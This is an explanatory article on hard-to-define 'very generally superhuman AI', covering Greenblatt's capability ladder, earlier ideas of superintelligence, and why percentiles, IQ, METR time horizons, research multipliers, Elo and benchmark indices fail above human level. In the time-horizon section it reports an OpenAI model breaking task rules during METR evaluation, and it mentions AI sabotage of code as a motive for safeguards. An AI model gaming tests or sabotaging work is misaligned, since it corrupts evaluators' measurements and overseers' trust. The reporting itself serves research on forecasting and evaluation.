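# Very Generally Superhuman AI: Why Capability Beyond the Best Human Experts Is Hard to Describe and Forecast

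## What is very generally superhuman AI?

Very generally superhuman AI is hypothetical artificial intelligence that would greatly outperform the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks and work faster than they do. A cognitive task here means any work that a person can do remotely through a computer, so writing software, proving a theorem and negotiating a contract by email all count, but laying bricks does not. AI far above human ability is more commonly called superintelligence, but authors differ on how capable an AI must be to qualify.

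The phrase "very generally superhuman AI" comes from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an organisation that studies the safety of advanced AI. In December 2024 he published *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration*, a post that sets out a series of capability levels with very generally superhuman AI as the highest. He introduced that level in two sentences, warning in the second that it is "much less precise" than the ones below it and that "it is very hard to say much at all about such systems".

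A system's capability level matters for catastrophic risk because a safeguard that works on one system may fail on a more capable one. For example, human reviewers can catch sabotage only in code they understand. Many developers have also agreed to what the grantmaker Open Philanthropy calls "if-then commitments", which are promises to take specific precautions once their systems reach certain capability thresholds. These promises do little good if nobody can tell when a system has reached a threshold.

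### Greenblatt's ladder

Greenblatt wanted the ladder so that people discussing misalignment, the risk that AI systems pursue aims their developers did not intend, could specify how capable a system they have in mind. He measured capability by usefulness for AI research. A "3x AI" is as useful to an AI company for making more powerful AI as having its employees work three times faster, and a "10x AI" is as useful as having them work ten times faster. The baseline is the same staff with only the AI systems that were public in January 2023, and the company gets a reasonable period, say six months, to fit the new system into its work.

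He chose such a specific definition because he was ultimately worried about AI that greatly accelerates research and development, especially research on AI, which could soon lead to much more capable systems. He counted only the labour that goes into research, not overall progress, because progress also depends on computing power. Two people can agree about how capable an AI is and still disagree about how much a shortage of chips would limit it.

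Greenblatt also considered rating AI by the length of task it can do, in human working time, but doubted that length would prove to be the key variable and had little feel for what the various lengths would be like in practice. Plain descriptions of how smart a system seems have their uses, he thought, but people already disagree about them radically. He made some anyway, along with rough guesses at the rest:

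| Rung | Comparison with people | Overall AI progress | Task length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3x AI | A pretty junior engineer (bottom quarter of Google's new junior hires), but very fast and hugely knowledgeable, and sometimes really stupid | About 1.6 times faster | 4 hours (???) |
| 10x AI | The median engineer at a top AI company, though somewhat less robust | About 3.2 times faster | 2 days (???) |
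| Top-expert-dominating AI | Roughly as smart as a top human expert, with other advantages on top | "Very unclear"; perhaps 15 times faster | Over a year |
| Very generally superhuman AI | ??? | ??? | ??? |

Even the lowest rung's figures, 4 hours and 2 days, have question marks after them, so none of these estimates is firm. But people can still argue about the lower rungs. One reader replied to the post that OpenAI's o3 plausibly felt as smart as a junior Google hire at the 60th percentile, and anyone who has worked with junior engineers can have an opinion on that. The estimate of overall progress breaks down at the third rung because it depends heavily on what the systems cost, how fast they run and how well research divides into parallel pieces. Greenblatt gave no comparison to an engineer, speed-up or task length for the top rung. He wrote that everything there is "really, really hard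 to predict", as opposed to merely very hard.

He also restricted his guesses to something like a "nearcast", a future in which AI methods have not changed massively from their current direction. That assumption looks weakest at the highest capability levels, where AI systems would presumably have done much of the design work.

The third rung, top-expert-dominating AI or TED-AI, has a much tighter definition than the fourth. TED-AI strictly dominates top human experts in virtually all cognitive tasks, works at least twice as fast, and costs no more than five times as much. An AI that beats every mathematician but cannot read a chart does not qualify, because it lacks the required breadth. Greenblatt mentioned vision as a weakness a system might have to overcome to qualify.

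The cost condition has a small history. Greenblatt first required the AI to be twice as cheap as the expert, then saw a flaw: once AI dominates experts, wages should fall and computing prices should rise until employers hardly care which of the two they hire. An AI could be as good as anyone liked and still fail a test of cheapness. The human side of the comparison needed a restriction too. Its experts may use only AI from January 2023 or earlier, because an expert who hands the whole job to a modern AI would turn the contest into one between the AI and itself. (Greenblatt has since relaxed the definition to set aside narrow experience specific to one job.)

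In his account, TED-AI is the level at which human cognitive labour becomes obsolete. Some people call this level artificial general intelligence (AGI). He later regretted leaving out a level for AI that can fully automate AI research, which he thought would probably be somewhat below TED-AI.

At the highest level, very generally superhuman AIs are defined as "generally qualitatively much more capable than humans", and they "greatly dominate" humans in virtually all cognitive tasks while being faster. This definition covers the same range of tasks as the one for TED-AI, but it replaces "strictly" with "greatly" and "at least twice as fast" with "faster", and it drops the limit on cost. It contains no numbers, and its meaning depends mostly on the word "qualitatively".

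As of early October 2026, AI is below TED-AI, but it has been improving faster than it used to. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on Epoch's index of AI capabilities grew almost twice as fast in the two years to late 2025 as in the two years before. The speedup roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop about automating AI research, describes AI systems as increasingly integral to research at leading AI companies. It notes that some observers take this as evidence that full automation of that research is on the way.

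### Earlier versions of the idea

The idea is much older than the phrase. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) imagined a machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could design a still better one. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion".

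Good was willing to guess at how the first such machine would work. He thought it would probably contain vast artificial neural circuitry, and that his own theory of the brain would explain part of its behaviour. He wrote only this about the machines that would come after it: "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" Greenblatt's descriptions stopped near the same point almost sixty years later. Good stopped there because he could reason only about a machine that people would build from ideas they already had.

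In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) distinguished two kinds of superhuman intelligence. "Weak superhumanity" is a mind like ours running very fast. "Strong superhumanity" involves more than extra speed, and Vinge found it "hard to say precisely" what it would be like. To show that the difference was profound, he asked whether a dog's mind running at very high speed would gain any human insight from a thousand years of living as a dog. He complained that most speculation about superintelligence seemed to assume the weak kind.

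The dog example shows that a mind can become faster without becoming better. It is weaker evidence about people, who can write things down, build instruments and divide up work in ways that dogs cannot, so a very fast human mind might achieve much more than the comparison suggests. Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) debated on a mailing list whether humans could make any sense of much greater minds. Hal Finney described the attractive analogy that such a mind would be to a human as a human is to an insect, and noted that it would imply that any attempt at analysis is hopeless.

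In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) defined a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". The fields he had in mind ranged from creative work in science to wisdom and dealing with other people. He did not count companies or the scientific community, because although they can do things that no individual can, they are worse than a single brain at many tasks. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* has the wording that later writers quote most, an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". Greenblatt's top rung is similar.

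The book also extended Vinge's split to three forms of superintelligence. *Superintelligence 5*, a guide to the chapter for an online reading group, summarises them. A speed superintelligence does what a human does, only faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together, and a quality superintelligence can carry out intellectual tasks that humans in practice cannot do at all. The guide compares these to a baker improving by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes or baking better ones.

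Ten times the speed and ten times as many workers are both definite quantities, even though ten people looking for one fact on the internet will not find it ten times sooner. According to the guide, it is not obvious how to multiply the quality of an intelligence by a particular factor. This partly explains why Greenblatt's definition, which puts quality first, has no numbers.

### Defining, measuring and forecasting

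Good, Vinge and Bostrom said little about what superhuman minds would be like, but all three gave dates for their arrival. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. Vinge said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, and Bostrom made a case for the first third of the twenty-first century. Vinge and Bostrom could give dates because they were largely forecasting computer hardware. Bostrom put the capacity of the human brain at between 10<sup>14</sup> and 10<sup>17</sup> operations a second, and calculated that supercomputers would reach the low estimate between 2004 and 2008 and the high one between about 2015 and 2024. This calculation estimates when hardware would match the brain, but not how far a machine might surpass it or what the machine could then do.

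People often conflate three questions about superhuman AI that are better kept separate: whether anyone can define this level of capability, whether anyone can measure if a system has reached it, and whether anyone can forecast when it will arrive or what will follow.

Greenblatt's definition can tell which systems qualify at the extremes, as Bostrom's could when he used it to exclude companies. Systems in between are harder to classify, partly because ability is not one quantity. A capability profile lists what a system can do task by task, and people call the profile jagged when its strengths and weaknesses differ greatly from a human's. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, publishes indicators of this kind, with separate scales for nine domains that include language, social interaction, creativity, vision and robotic intelligence. Each scale has five levels. An AI system at level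 5 can replicate all aspects of the corresponding human ability, so a system that matched people at language and one that far surpassed them would both be rated 5.

One way to describe ability above the best human is by rank. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* does this by imagining a search across ten different Earths for the best person in a profession. This gives "better than the best" a definite meaning, at least for someone willing to guess how good that person would be. But that person is hypothetical and cannot be tested, so the definition does not provide a measurement.

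Researchers mostly measure and compare AI systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Benchmarks have two problems that a better definition of the top level of capability would not solve. First, researchers mainly track progress on whatever benchmarks can easily measure, which Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* likens to searching under the streetlight. It proposes regularly trying AI on real work tasks and having people judge the results, although this would be less rigorous. Second, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) found in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, which means that the top systems score so close to the maximum that the test no longer separates them.

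Forecasts depend heavily on definitions. Sarma and colleagues (writing for the research organisation RAND, with language models doing most of the drafting and people checking it) cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires businesses to put the machines to work. A casual reader might take these two milestones for the same thing, though the forecasts are 69 years apart. Rewording the question about a single milestone could also move the answer by ten to fifteen years. Clearer terms would settle only part of the argument, because people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, still reach very different conclusions about timing and risk.

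A forecast also doesn't require a good definition. Greenblatt said he could say hardly anything about very generally superhuman AI, but he still predicted that 3x AIs would arrive more than a year before it. His prediction covers only order and spacing, but it is specific enough that it could be proven wrong, and someone deciding how long a safeguard must last could use it.

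## Why do the usual scales stop working above the best humans?

Most numbers that people attach to AI capability are human-relative, meaning their units come from human performance, such as a place in a ranking of people or an hour of a skilled worker's time. These scales are easy to understand because people already know roughly what a day's work or a junior engineer is like. But they run short of units near the best human performance. A few other scales compare AI systems with each other or with sets of test questions. These can keep rising past any human level, but their numbers are harder to interpret.

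### Percentiles and IQ

A percentile is the share of a group that a person or machine outperforms. An AI system that detects pneumonia better than three in four radiologists is at the 75th percentile of radiologists, but above the 99th percentile of all people, because fewer than one person in a hundred is a radiologist. Anyone quoting a percentile therefore has to name the group, but they don't need a unit of skill, only a record of who did better than whom.

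Percentiles end at 100, so an AI system slightly better than the best person in the group gets the same score as one that would beat that system every time. The scale also compresses differences in skill just below 100. In a group of a million chess players, the champion and the hundredth-best player are both at the 99.99th percentile or above, although the champion would usually win.

IQ scores have this problem too, even though they have no obvious maximum, because an IQ is a percentile in different units. Test designers give the same questions to a large sample of people, set the average score to 100, and spread the other scores along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15 points. About two-thirds of people therefore fall within 15 points of the average. Someone with an IQ of 130 is two standard deviations above average and has done better than about 98% of people.

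On this curve, about one person in eight billion would score 195 or higher, and eight billion is roughly the number of people alive. A score of 200 would be one in 77 billion, and 210 would be one in nine trillion. Test designers have nobody to calibrate such scores on, and real tests stop at around 160. Redwood Research's idea of searching ten Earths for the best person would raise the top of the scale by only about five points.

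People can extend standard deviations past the human range when the quantity has a unit of its own. Suppose men's heights average 175 centimetres with a standard deviation of 7. A ten-metre tree is about 118 standard deviations taller than the average man, and the figure makes sense because a centimetre is the same length on a tree as on a man. Intelligence has no such unit. The number of correct answers can't serve as one, because every test has a maximum score, and one more correct answer may take a little more ability or a great deal more.

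In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom wrote that even if we knew a future AI would have an IQ of 6,455, we would have no idea what it could do. An IQ of 130 is informative because researchers have data on how people with that score do at school and at work, but there are no such data for 6,455. The AI might not even have the general intelligence of an ordinary adult, since it could be a collection of special-purpose programs that solve IQ puzzles and do little else.

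Nobody could establish the score of 6,455 that his example takes for granted, because it is about 424 standard deviations above average and matches no rank in any real population. His worry about special-purpose programs also applies to ordinary scores. People who are good at IQ puzzles tend to be good at many other things, but an AI that scores 130 may be unable to do work that nearly any person with that score could do.

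### Time horizons

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, rates them by the length of the tasks they can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines a system's 50% time horizon as how long humans typically take to do the tasks that the system completes half the time. A system with a two-hour horizon has about an even chance of completing a job that takes a person two hours. The two hours describe how hard the job is, but an AI system that succeeds usually finishes several times faster.

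According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organisation first pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks. It averages the times of those who succeed, using a geometric mean so that a few very slow attempts count for less. An AI system then tries each task six times. METR fits a curve to the results, on which the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%. In symbols, the chance *p* of completing a task that takes a person time *t* is

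*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)<sup>β</sup>)

where *h* is the horizon and β sets how steeply the curve falls. When *t* equals *h*, *p* is one half. If β is 1, the system has a 20% chance at a task four times as long as its horizon and an 80% chance at one a quarter as long.

Actual results are less smooth than the curve. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5, whose horizon is a little over two hours, always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can score them. The people whose times METR uses are experienced but have no prior context for each task, so an eight-hour task is closer to a day's work for a new hire than for someone who already knows the project.

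Within these limits, the scale covers an unusually wide range of ability. *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* notes that a single plot includes both GPT-2, which could barely write a coherent paragraph, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can write complex programs in one go. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the horizon is about 3.5 minutes for an early version of GPT-4, an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 5 hours 20 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. METR later corrected a mistake in its fitting method, so these figures are approximate.

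Equal steps on this scale differ in difficulty, even in the human range. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's data without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. He found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes and rises steadily outside that range. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

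The human times are uncertain too. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that errors in these times changed how fast the horizon doubles by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But the horizons themselves would be wrong by a factor of 2.3 if METR's times were all too high or too low by about as much as people typically differ from one another. Taking people's failed attempts into account would raise the horizon estimates by 28% to 47%.

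Naam's broader objection, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, is that the test tasks are much tidier than real research. He cites data from inside OpenAI showing that the length of task AI completes with 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. METR also warns that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work, and has found that AI does substantially worse when people judge the results as a whole. So a long horizon on METR's tasks doesn't show that a system is close to the best humans in general.

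METR has more trouble measuring systems with very long horizons. In May 2026, it reported a horizon of "at least 16 hours" for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives an uncertainty range of 8.5 to 55 hours for the estimate. Only 5 of METR's 228 tasks were 16 hours or longer. Many of the task lengths were also estimates. In January 2026, METR had timed people on just 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

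METR can only find where the curve crosses 50% if a system fails often enough. The same problem can arise with short tasks. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* measures how well GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, does without writing out its reasoning. Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of 37 sets of questions, so the curve fitted poorly. Even a rough estimate, of 8 minutes to an hour, involved adding ten fake sets of longer tasks.

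Cheating can affect horizon estimates even more than a shortage of tasks. In June 2026 METR said it could not produce a robust horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model. The reported values are 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours, depending on how one scores the runs in which the model broke the rules. The choice of scoring rule therefore changes the estimate by a factor of more than twenty.

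METR has since tried to raise the ceiling of its tests. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented its next round of results in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added far longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one of these, AI models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. There is therefore still plenty to measure below the level of the best humans, at least on work that needs judgement.

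Each extension costs more than the last, because METR has to time people doing longer tasks. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, worried in December 2025 that METR would give up measuring horizons by 2027 for this reason. The November update suggests that he was too pessimistic about how soon METR would stop, but timing a year-long task would still require somebody to spend a year on it.

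Even unlimited money for long tasks would not let the scale extend far above human ability. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) interprets a horizon as the task length beyond which an employer would do better to hire a person. If an AI system outperforms people at every length, there is no such point and its horizon is infinite, which an exponential trend never reaches. The project therefore expects the trend to become steeper than exponential if such a system is ever to exist.

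This argument depends on comparing the AI with a person. METR's definition uses a 50% chance of success, and a system could have that chance at every task length while a good human expert did better. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) likens METR's horizon to the average time a machine runs before it makes a mistake. An infinite horizon would then mean that the machine had stopped making mistakes on one kind of work, and its success rate had reached 100%. It might still lack creativity or the ability to learn on the job. Another system could be much more capable even at the tested skills, solving harder problems with less computing power, and still have the same infinite horizon.

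Tasks beyond every human expert can't be placed on METR's scale of task length. METR measures how long people take to complete a task, and estimates the time when it has no reliable measurements. For these tasks there is no human time to measure, and an estimate would have to be about hypothetical people who could complete them. A very generally superhuman AI would presumably stand out most on such tasks.

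### The research labour multiplier

The "3x" and "10x" on the lower rungs of Greenblatt's ladder are research labour multipliers, which measure an AI's usefulness by how much it speeds up the company's staff. A company could in principle estimate these without a test that has right answers, by running trials in which engineers work with and without AI and comparing how much they get done.

To estimate how much faster AI progress as a whole would be, Greenblatt assumed in *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* that two-fifths of progress comes from better software and that AI speeds up only that part. Some of the gain is lost because researchers have to wait for computing power to run their experiments. If *m* is the multiplier and *b* is the share of the gain lost in this way, then

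overall speed-up = 2/5 × ((*m* − 1)(1 − *b*) + 1) + 3/5

For a 3x AI he guessed that a quarter of the gain would be lost, which is where his figure of 1.6 comes from. He also thought that taking the square root of the multiplier was a reasonable starting guess for the effect of limited computing power. On that rule, √*m* replaces everything inside the outer brackets. Greenblatt worked out the first two columns below for 3x and 10x AI, and the other figures come from applying his assumptions in the same way:

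| Labour multiplier | Overall speed-up, nothing lost | Half the gain lost | Square root of the multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | 1.8 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 10x | 4.6 | 2.8 | 1.9 |
| 30x | 12.6 | 6.8 | 2.8 |

At 3x the assumptions give similar answers, but at 30x the highest answer is 4.5 times the lowest. The gap matters because Greenblatt expected the losses to grow as AI sped up research, so forecasters can't assume the loss they observe at 3x will also apply at 30x.

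The same difficulty arises when someone infers the multiplier from how fast AI is improving. The roughly 15-fold speed-up that Greenblatt mentioned for top-expert-dominating AI would require a multiplier of 36 if nothing is lost, 71 if half the gain is lost, and about 1,300 under the square-root rule.

Something similar is already true of present systems. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI) describes what METR found after studying internal data at Anthropic for 11 weeks. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI, though Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind that number. If AI alone made progress 1.8 times faster, Greenblatt's formula gives a multiplier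 of 3, 5 or 9 under the three assumptions. This is only a rough illustration, because METR compared Anthropic with itself a year earlier, while Greenblatt's baseline is the AI of January 2023.

The multiplier leaves out computing power, but it has a different weakness because it describes AI as a quantity of human work. Staff who work a thousand times faster still have human ideas. If an AI finds an approach they would never have thought of, it is unclear what multiplier the company should give it.

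One reader of Greenblatt's post noticed a version of this problem in existing systems. Companies train reasoning models partly by having other AI systems generate data and check answers, and the reader wondered whether that method would work at all without AI, however fast the staff worked. If it wouldn't, the AI that helped train the first reasoning models might already count as more than a 2x AI, which Greenblatt clearly didn't intend.

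Greenblatt replied that he meant only work that employees would do themselves or typically do, and admitted that this made the definition less precise. The reader then pointed out the opposite risk, that the revised multiplier would miss an AI that was poor at employees' usual work but so good at mass-producing training exercises for other AIs that it set off an intelligence explosion. The reader thought this unlikely in the short term, but the two cases suggest that the multiplier works best while AI is doing recognisably human jobs.

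Greenblatt himself thought the multiplier would generally become less helpful once human labour is obsolete, at least for discussing the risks of misalignment and how to reduce them. This was partly because we understand even less about what the systems will be like after that point. People can picture a 10x AI as something like a very fast colleague. A 1,000x AI and a 10,000x AI might differ enormously in what they can do and in which safeguards would work on them, but we can't tell how from the multipliers.

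### Elo ratings and the Epoch Capabilities Index

An Elo rating compares players with each other, so a machine can take the place of a person at any point on the scale. It is best known from chess. If player A has the rating *R*<sub>A</sub> and player B has *R*<sub>B</sub>, then A's expected score in a game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as a half, is

*E* = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>(*R*<sub>B</sub> − *R*<sub>A</sub>)/400</sup>)

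In 2025 the best human chess player had a rating of 2837, and the strongest programs were at about 3700. That gap predicts that the human would score about seven points in a thousand games against one of those programs.

As Ord explains, an Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic quantity, the player's strength. If one player is ten times as strong as another, the odds of the first beating the second are ten to one, which corresponds to a lead of 400 Elo points. Elo has an advantage over IQ because a 400-point lead predicts the same score between two programs as between two club players, even if no human could follow the programs' games.

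The ratings still depend on having suitable opponents. If a program improved from 3700 to 4100, its expected score against the best human would rise from 0.993 to 0.9993, and detecting the difference would take thousands of games. Testers therefore rate programs mainly on games between them. Since the programs play few rated games against people, even the 863-point lead is approximate. In a game where perfect play leads to a draw, ratings would stop rising once programs played perfectly, because two perfect players would draw every time.

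A higher chess rating predicts better results only in chess. From a 400-point gain, one can estimate how often a program should beat its old version, but not what new ideas it has or how well it would do at other work. Bostrom dismissed Elo ratings as a measure of superintelligence because few people would care how often such a system wins at chess. Elo ratings also require an opponent, which most cognitive tasks do not have.

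The Epoch Capabilities Index applies a similar idea to benchmarks. Epoch AI's statistical model assigns each AI system a capability and each benchmark a difficulty. The further a system's capability exceeds a benchmark's difficulty, the higher its predicted score. Because many systems have been tested on some of the same benchmarks, Epoch can compare two systems that never took the same test. It set the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The calculation does not use human performance, so the index can rise past human level without a change in method.

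However, a system with full marks on every benchmark would have no finite score, just as the Elo formula gives an expected score of 1 only for an infinite lead. As systems improve, Epoch needs new questions that the best ones get wrong. *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* notes that nobody has yet built benchmarks hard enough to challenge the AIs of future years. Somebody also has to know the right answers, which becomes harder once the questions are beyond human experts.

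There is also disagreement about what a point on such an index means. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that AI has no equivalent of the Celsius scale, on which every degree is the same size. A better benchmark score is evidence that one system is more capable than another, but not of how much more capable it is. Lewis accepts that the order of systems is roughly right, but objects to claims about the size or speed of improvements, because those claims need units of equal size.

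METR's finding about Anthropic is a claim of this kind. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, describes it as roughly twice as much progress on the Epoch index since October 2025 as before. If points are easier to gain higher up the index, part of that acceleration comes from the scale, and if they are harder to gain, the true acceleration is larger. The finding is still informative, because the line on METR's chart became steeper quite suddenly, and a gradual change in the size of a point would not easily explain that. But the problem gets worse over longer distances. Someone who says that an AI is as far above the best human as the best human is above a beginner is assuming that points keep the same value over a range where nobody has tested them.

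Equal gains in a benchmark score can have very unequal effects. *General capability* gives the example of scientific breakthroughs, where any success rate above zero would be transformative and further improvement would matter much less. An index that combines many benchmarks could rise by the same amount when a system makes its first breakthrough as when it becomes slightly more reliable at work people can already do.

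## What does being better at nearly every cognitive task require?

An index that combines many tests can rise while a system stays poor at some kinds of work. Greenblatt's top two rungs are stricter. A top-expert-dominating AI has to beat the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, so it doesn't qualify until it has overcome nearly all its weaknesses. By then it will probably be far ahead of the experts on most other tasks.

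### Why the weakest tasks matter most

*Human-Level AI* (2014), a page by the research group AI Impacts, applies this argument to a lower bar. If "human-level" means at least as good as a person at every mental skill, the first machine to qualify will be much better than a person at many of them. The page also considers a looser standard, under which a machine only has to be competitive with a person overall, but finds it hard to define. For example, companies already pay more for some machines than for a worker, so by that measure a microscope might count as superhuman.

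A simple model gives an idea of how far ahead the AI would be. Suppose its lead over the best expert varies from task to task along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A negative lead means that the expert is better. If the average lead is zero, the AI wins on half of all tasks, and to win on more of them it needs a higher average:

| Share of tasks on which the AI leads | Average lead needed | Share of tasks with a lead above 1 |
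|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 16% |
| 95% | 1.64 | 74% |
| 99% | 2.33 | 91% |
| 99.9% | 3.09 | 98% |

Greenblatt never put a number on "virtually all". It could reasonably mean 95% or 99.9%, but 99.9% requires almost twice the average lead. If the average rose by one unit a year, the AI would meet the 95% standard about 20 months after matching experts on its typical task, and the 99.9% standard 17 months after that. Removing the word "virtually" would require a still larger lead. To have a 50% chance of winning on every task, the AI would need an average lead of about 3.2 units with a thousand unrelated tasks and 4.8 with a million.

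These leads are measured in units of the AI's own unevenness across tasks. An AI with the same lead over experts on every task could qualify with a tiny lead, and doubling an AI's unevenness would double the lead it needs. The model also assumes that leads on different tasks share a unit, which is doubtful for the same reasons that IQ points and benchmark points are hard to interpret above the human range. On some tasks, a large lead is impossible. A careful accountant can add up a column of figures perfectly, so an AI can only be faster.

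The shape of the curve matters most for the strictest standards. If extreme strengths and weaknesses are more common than on a bell curve, as in a Laplace distribution, the average lead needed for 95% of tasks hardly changes, but the lead needed for 99.9% rises from 3.09 to 4.39. Nobody knows which shape is right, because testers are least likely to have found a system's rarest weaknesses.

Unevenness may persist as systems improve. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) estimated several AI systems' abilities in eight areas and found profiles of broadly similar shape at different overall levels. Language, social cognition and memory for facts were among the strongest areas. Planning actions and object permanence, the understanding that things still exist when out of sight, were among the weakest. This fits a model in which the average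 rises and the spread stays the same, but the study compared different systems rather than following one line of systems over time. Developers could also train specifically on the weak areas, which would narrow the spread and reduce the lead an AI needs.

The percentages also depend on how people count tasks. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) points out that there is no standard distribution of tasks on which to compare AI with humans. Suppose an AI leads on 95 tasks out of 100. If we split each of those 95 into five smaller tasks and leave the other five whole, the AI leads on 99% of the new list without having improved.

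### How superhuman would TED-AI be?

*A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* compares TED-AI with a top human expert. One reader disputed the comparison, expecting such a system to feel much smarter than a top expert in more than half of domains but to have a few surprising weaknesses that its other advantages would do little to fix.

The reader argued that if AI cost half as much as people at every task, at today's computing prices, the change would be less dramatic than it sounds. Spending on computing is small compared with spending on human thinking, so most of the income from cognitive work would still go to people. TED-AI is more impressive because its abilities are uneven. It may cost up to five times as much as an expert, but if it comes near that limit only on the task where it compares worst with people, it must be far superhuman on most other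 tasks.

Who is right depends on whether speed, knowledge and many copies can make up for weak judgement. If they can, an AI might dominate every field while seeming no cleverer than an expert in any of them. If they can't, developers have to raise the system's underlying ability until it is good enough in its worst areas, which will probably improve its best areas too.

I find no test that settles this, but existing systems have had weaknesses that extra speed would not obviously fix.

 

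*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested ten broad abilities, each worth 10% of the total score. GPT-5 scored 57% overall, with full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories. Running such a system faster would not help it remember last week's work, though a developer might work around this by giving it a searchable file of notes.

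Their score is an average, but they count a system as AGI only at 100%, when no weak areas are left. A system that scores 90% could still be unable to store any new memories. *Does It Matter That Intelligence Isn't One-Dimensional?* proposes a similar threshold without the scoring, under which AI becomes AGI when it has no blatant deficiencies left compared with people. This threshold is easy to apply while the deficiencies are obvious, but later, whether a system meets it will depend on how hard people look for them.

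Anyone who judges AI by what it does best would consider it superhuman before it met standards like these. According to *On Jaggedness* (2026), whether people emphasise AI's best or worst performance tends to correlate with how capable they think it is overall. Two people could therefore agree on everything a system can do and still disagree about whether it is superhuman.

### Experience specific to one job

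Another objection was that the original definition of TED-AI required knowledge an AI could not get in advance. A reader gave the example of engineers deep in the computer chip supply chain, who know in great detail how to manage their own operation. An AI might be able to take over the job after a month of learning from them, but not on its first day. The reader thought this could delay TED-AI until long after AI was far better than people at all the important tasks, because companies would already have made the effort to train it on those.

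In the model above, these jobs limit the share of tasks an AI can win. If 3% of tasks depend on such knowledge and the AI loses all of them, it can win at most 97%, however capable it becomes at the rest.

Greenblatt agreed that he had left this unclear. He now uses "TED-AI" to mean an AI that an employer would strictly prefer to hire over any human expert in important fields such as mechanical engineering or drone research, setting aside narrow, very job-specific experience. This is a fairer comparison, because a brilliant engineer from another company wouldn't know how the new one operates on the first day either.

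It still leaves open where narrow experience ends and skill begins. A surgeon's knowledge of where one hospital keeps its records is clearly narrow experience, but a chemist's sense of which reactions tend to fail could be either. One way to separate the two is by how long the AI would need to learn. The forecaster Tom Davidson counts a task as readily automatable if organisations could profitably make the necessary adjustments within a year. The reader thought a year was too long when the milestones might be only months apart.

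The new wording also compares whole jobs, and an employer might hire an AI that is worse than an expert at part of a job because it is much better at the rest. Taken literally, the new wording would set a lower standard and bring back the problem of the microscope. Greenblatt probably didn't intend this, since he added that the AI would dominate apart from the narrow expertise.

### Which humans should AI be compared with?

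Hendrycks and colleagues compare AI with one well-educated adult, and explicitly not with the combined knowledge and skills of all such adults. Greenblatt sets a much higher standard, comparing AI with the best mathematician at mathematics and the best negotiator at negotiation. No single person is both, so a system that only just matched all such experts in their own fields would already be far more capable than any human who has ever lived.

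The comparison also depends on which tools people may use. If experts may use the latest AI, every improvement in AI also improves the experts, so the standard keeps rising. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) gives the extreme case, in which people could match a superintelligence at any task by building one and asking it to do the task. The paper's own definition of superintelligence, which compares AI with large groups of experts, allows people only the technology of 2010.

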